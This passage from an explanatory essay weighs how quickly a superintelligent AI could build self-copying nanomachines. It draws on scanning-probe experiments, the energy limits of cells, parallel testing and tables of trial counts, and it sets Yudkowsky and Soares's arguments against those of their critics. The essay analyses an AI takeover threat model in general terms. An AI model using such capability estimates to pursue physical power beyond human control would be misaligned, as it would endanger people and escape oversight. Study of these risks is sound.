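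Builders could tolerate a higher failure rate if they corrected mistakes, or if they assembled a machine from small blocks and threw away any faulty blocks. Blue and colleagues have begun correcting mistakes by using their tool to pick up stray silicon atoms.

Speed is as great a problem. At one atom a minute, a single microscope would need about 1,900 years to place a billion atoms. AI can already do part of this kind of work with much less human help. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes an AI system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface, decides where each should go and moves them there with an STM, adjusting the voltage, current and speed as it learns. Moving loose molecules is easier than forming strong bonds, however. Building a copier would also require a way to run huge numbers of tools at once,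 which CBN has not shown.

### Whether cells leave room for improvement

Some critics think that nanoscale machines could never be much better than living cells, because cells are already close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. At body temperature, a machine has to use at least 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit of information it irreversibly erases or overwrites. A ribosome picks each amino acid from 20 kinds, which takes 4.3 bits, so the minimum energy would be about 1.3 × 10^-20 joules. A cell actually uses about four molecules of its fuel, ATP, for each amino acid, or 3.3 × 10^-19 joules. By this rough calculation, that is about 25 times the minimum, which is very good by the standards of human engineering and leaves limited room to improve.

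But energy efficiency is only one way a machine can be better. If Anyone Builds It notes that aircraft carry loads 10,000 times heavier than any bird can, at more than ten times the speed. Birds do not waste much energy, but they can't burn jet fuel or grow aluminium wings. Similarly, most proteins hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, and weakly bound molecules are easier to change a little at a time, but a designer isn't limited to such changes.

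Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell as an example of what stronger materials might allow. The cell would store oxygen at high pressure inside a shell of diamond or sapphire and deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural cell. They accept that this exact design might well fail and that nobody knows how to build it.

A biologist who commented on *For FAI* expects real nanoscale machines to have many of life's weaknesses. Cells make nearly everything from a few dozen kinds of small molecule, and about 10% of large proteins contain a wrong amino acid. Cells survive because they tolerate errors and constantly use energy for repairs. Machines that had to do the same would be harder to design than Drexler's rigid gears and arms, and less able to build whatever their owners wanted.

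This dispute matters less for the speed of copying than for what copiers could make. Even if artificial copiers could only match *E. coli*, they could still double every 20 minutes while their supplies lasted. But the limits of biology would restrict the range of things they could make, so they might produce 1,000 tonnes of something like bacteria and still be unable to build a spacecraft.

Engineered organisms might avoid some of the problems of diamond machines. One online proposal starts with a gram of fly-sized creatures that double every two days. After 50 doublings, or 100 days, they would weigh a billion tonnes, enough for ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each. They would then merge into large working bodies, in a process like a caterpillar turning into a butterfly. Tom Davidson objects, among other things, that there is no known case of many animals merging into one like this,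 and that larger and more sophisticated organisms generally take longer to reproduce. The 100 days also exclude design time, which might be very long.

### How many experiments the first copier would take

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that building nanotechnology is mostly a problem of thinking, and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They defend this view in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They concede the point behind Amdahl's law, that minds a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

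They then argue that better thinking can reduce the amount of testing, in several ways:

- finding the answer in observations that people have already made
- choosing a quicker test that is just as reliable
- running many rough tests at once instead of one careful test
- answering several questions with one complicated test
- building equipment that does the tests faster
- designing a device that works whichever of several guesses is right

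Running tests in parallel could save time. Suppose an experimenter has to find the right value of a setting among 1,024 possibilities, and each test shows whether the value tried is too high or too low. Testing one value per round and halving the range each time takes ten rounds. Running 31 tests per round narrows the range 32-fold each time, so the search takes two rounds. The parallel search uses 62 tests instead of ten but takes a fifth of the time.

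Parallel tests help much less when one problem hides another. The crystal growers at Livermore removed the impurities from their glass tanks, and only then learned that the crystals needed some of those impurities. Running more tanks at the start would not have revealed this. Nanotechnology could have many such problems, because when one device makes another, researchers can't test the second until the first works.

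Critics add that some physical facts are hard to calculate and have to be measured. The exact equation for the electrons in a molecule quickly becomes too large to solve as the number of electrons grows. If a computer describes space with ten positions along each of three directions, it needs 1,000 numbers to describe one electron and 10^30 to describe ten. Chemists therefore use approximations, and generally consider an error of about 0.04 eV good.

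In one case from CBN's experiments, calculations did not correctly predict which of two bonds would break. When the team pulls its tool away, the carbon stays on the chip if its bond to the tool breaks, but stays on the tool if its bond to the chip breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 eV for the bond to the tool and 5.139 eV for the bond to the chip, so the bond to the chip should be slightly more likely to break. In practice, the bond to the tool broke almost every time, which the team learned only by trying.

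The same experiments also support Yudkowsky and Soares. Blue and colleagues made a tool that removed silicon by replacing its germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the tool's bond to 5.488 eV. This time the calculated difference was large enough to trust, and the tool worked in all 163 attempts. On prepared silicon, the team did not need to predict where a loose carbon pair would land, because the hydrogen left it only one good place. A smart designer could choose methods like these, for which approximate theory is good enough, and avoid those that depend on tiny differences.

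The historical examples in *If Anyone Builds It* are less convincing. The Human Genome Project did most of its mapping in its last two years, using better methods. This shows that people can speed up a slow step, but the whole project still took 13 years instead of the planned 15. Einstein finished his theory of gravity in 1915 but had to wait until 1919 for its famous test during an eclipse. He already had evidence from an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which his theory explained, because astronomers had measured it decades earlier. Nobody has comparable measurements for the parts of a copier that nobody has made. The four-atom chains on CBN's chip, for instance, had never appeared in the scientific literature before.

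How much time an AI could save depends on how many trials must be done one after another. Suppose people would need 50 such week-long trials to develop a device. An AI that learned five times as much from each trial would need ten, and it might also halve the length of each trial.

| Assumptions | Trials in sequence | Time per trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one device | 50 | 1 week | 50 weeks |
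| AI with five times fewer trials | 10 | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| AI with five times fewer trials, each twice as fast | 10 | 3.5 days | 5 weeks |
| People, five generations of devices | 250 | 1 week | 4.8 years |
| AI with both gains, five generations of devices | 50 | 3.5 days | 25 weeks |

These gains make the work ten times faster, and even five generations of devices would take less than six months. But the times in the table apply only if a laboratory is ready on the first day. If an AI had to wait a year for an automated laboratory, a single device would take 57 weeks instead of five. The AI could start sooner by directing people in existing laboratories, but they would still have to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment. Some of the thinking would also take time, because accurate simulations of molecules can run for days or weeks on a supercomputer.

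Nobody knows whether 50 is close to the right number. One sceptic who takes nanotechnology seriously doubts that AI would speed up its development more than tenfold. Early machines would probably break down often and need unusually pure ingredients, so it would take several generations to make useful ones. Microscopes that can show single atoms are also slow to work with because even slight vibrations disturb them. A tenfold speedup would cut the physicist's 60 years to six, which is still too slow for Cotra's forecast of a year or two. A hundredfold speedup would cut them to about seven months.

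The 60-year estimate is based on today's small research effort, so an AI with many more laboratories could finish sooner even if it learned no more from each trial. In a debate with the physicist, one optimist gave about a 50% chance that a million superintelligences could build powerful self-copying machines within a few years, but admitted this was a guess. The physicist doubted that anyone could even assemble the equipment for so many experiments within a year.
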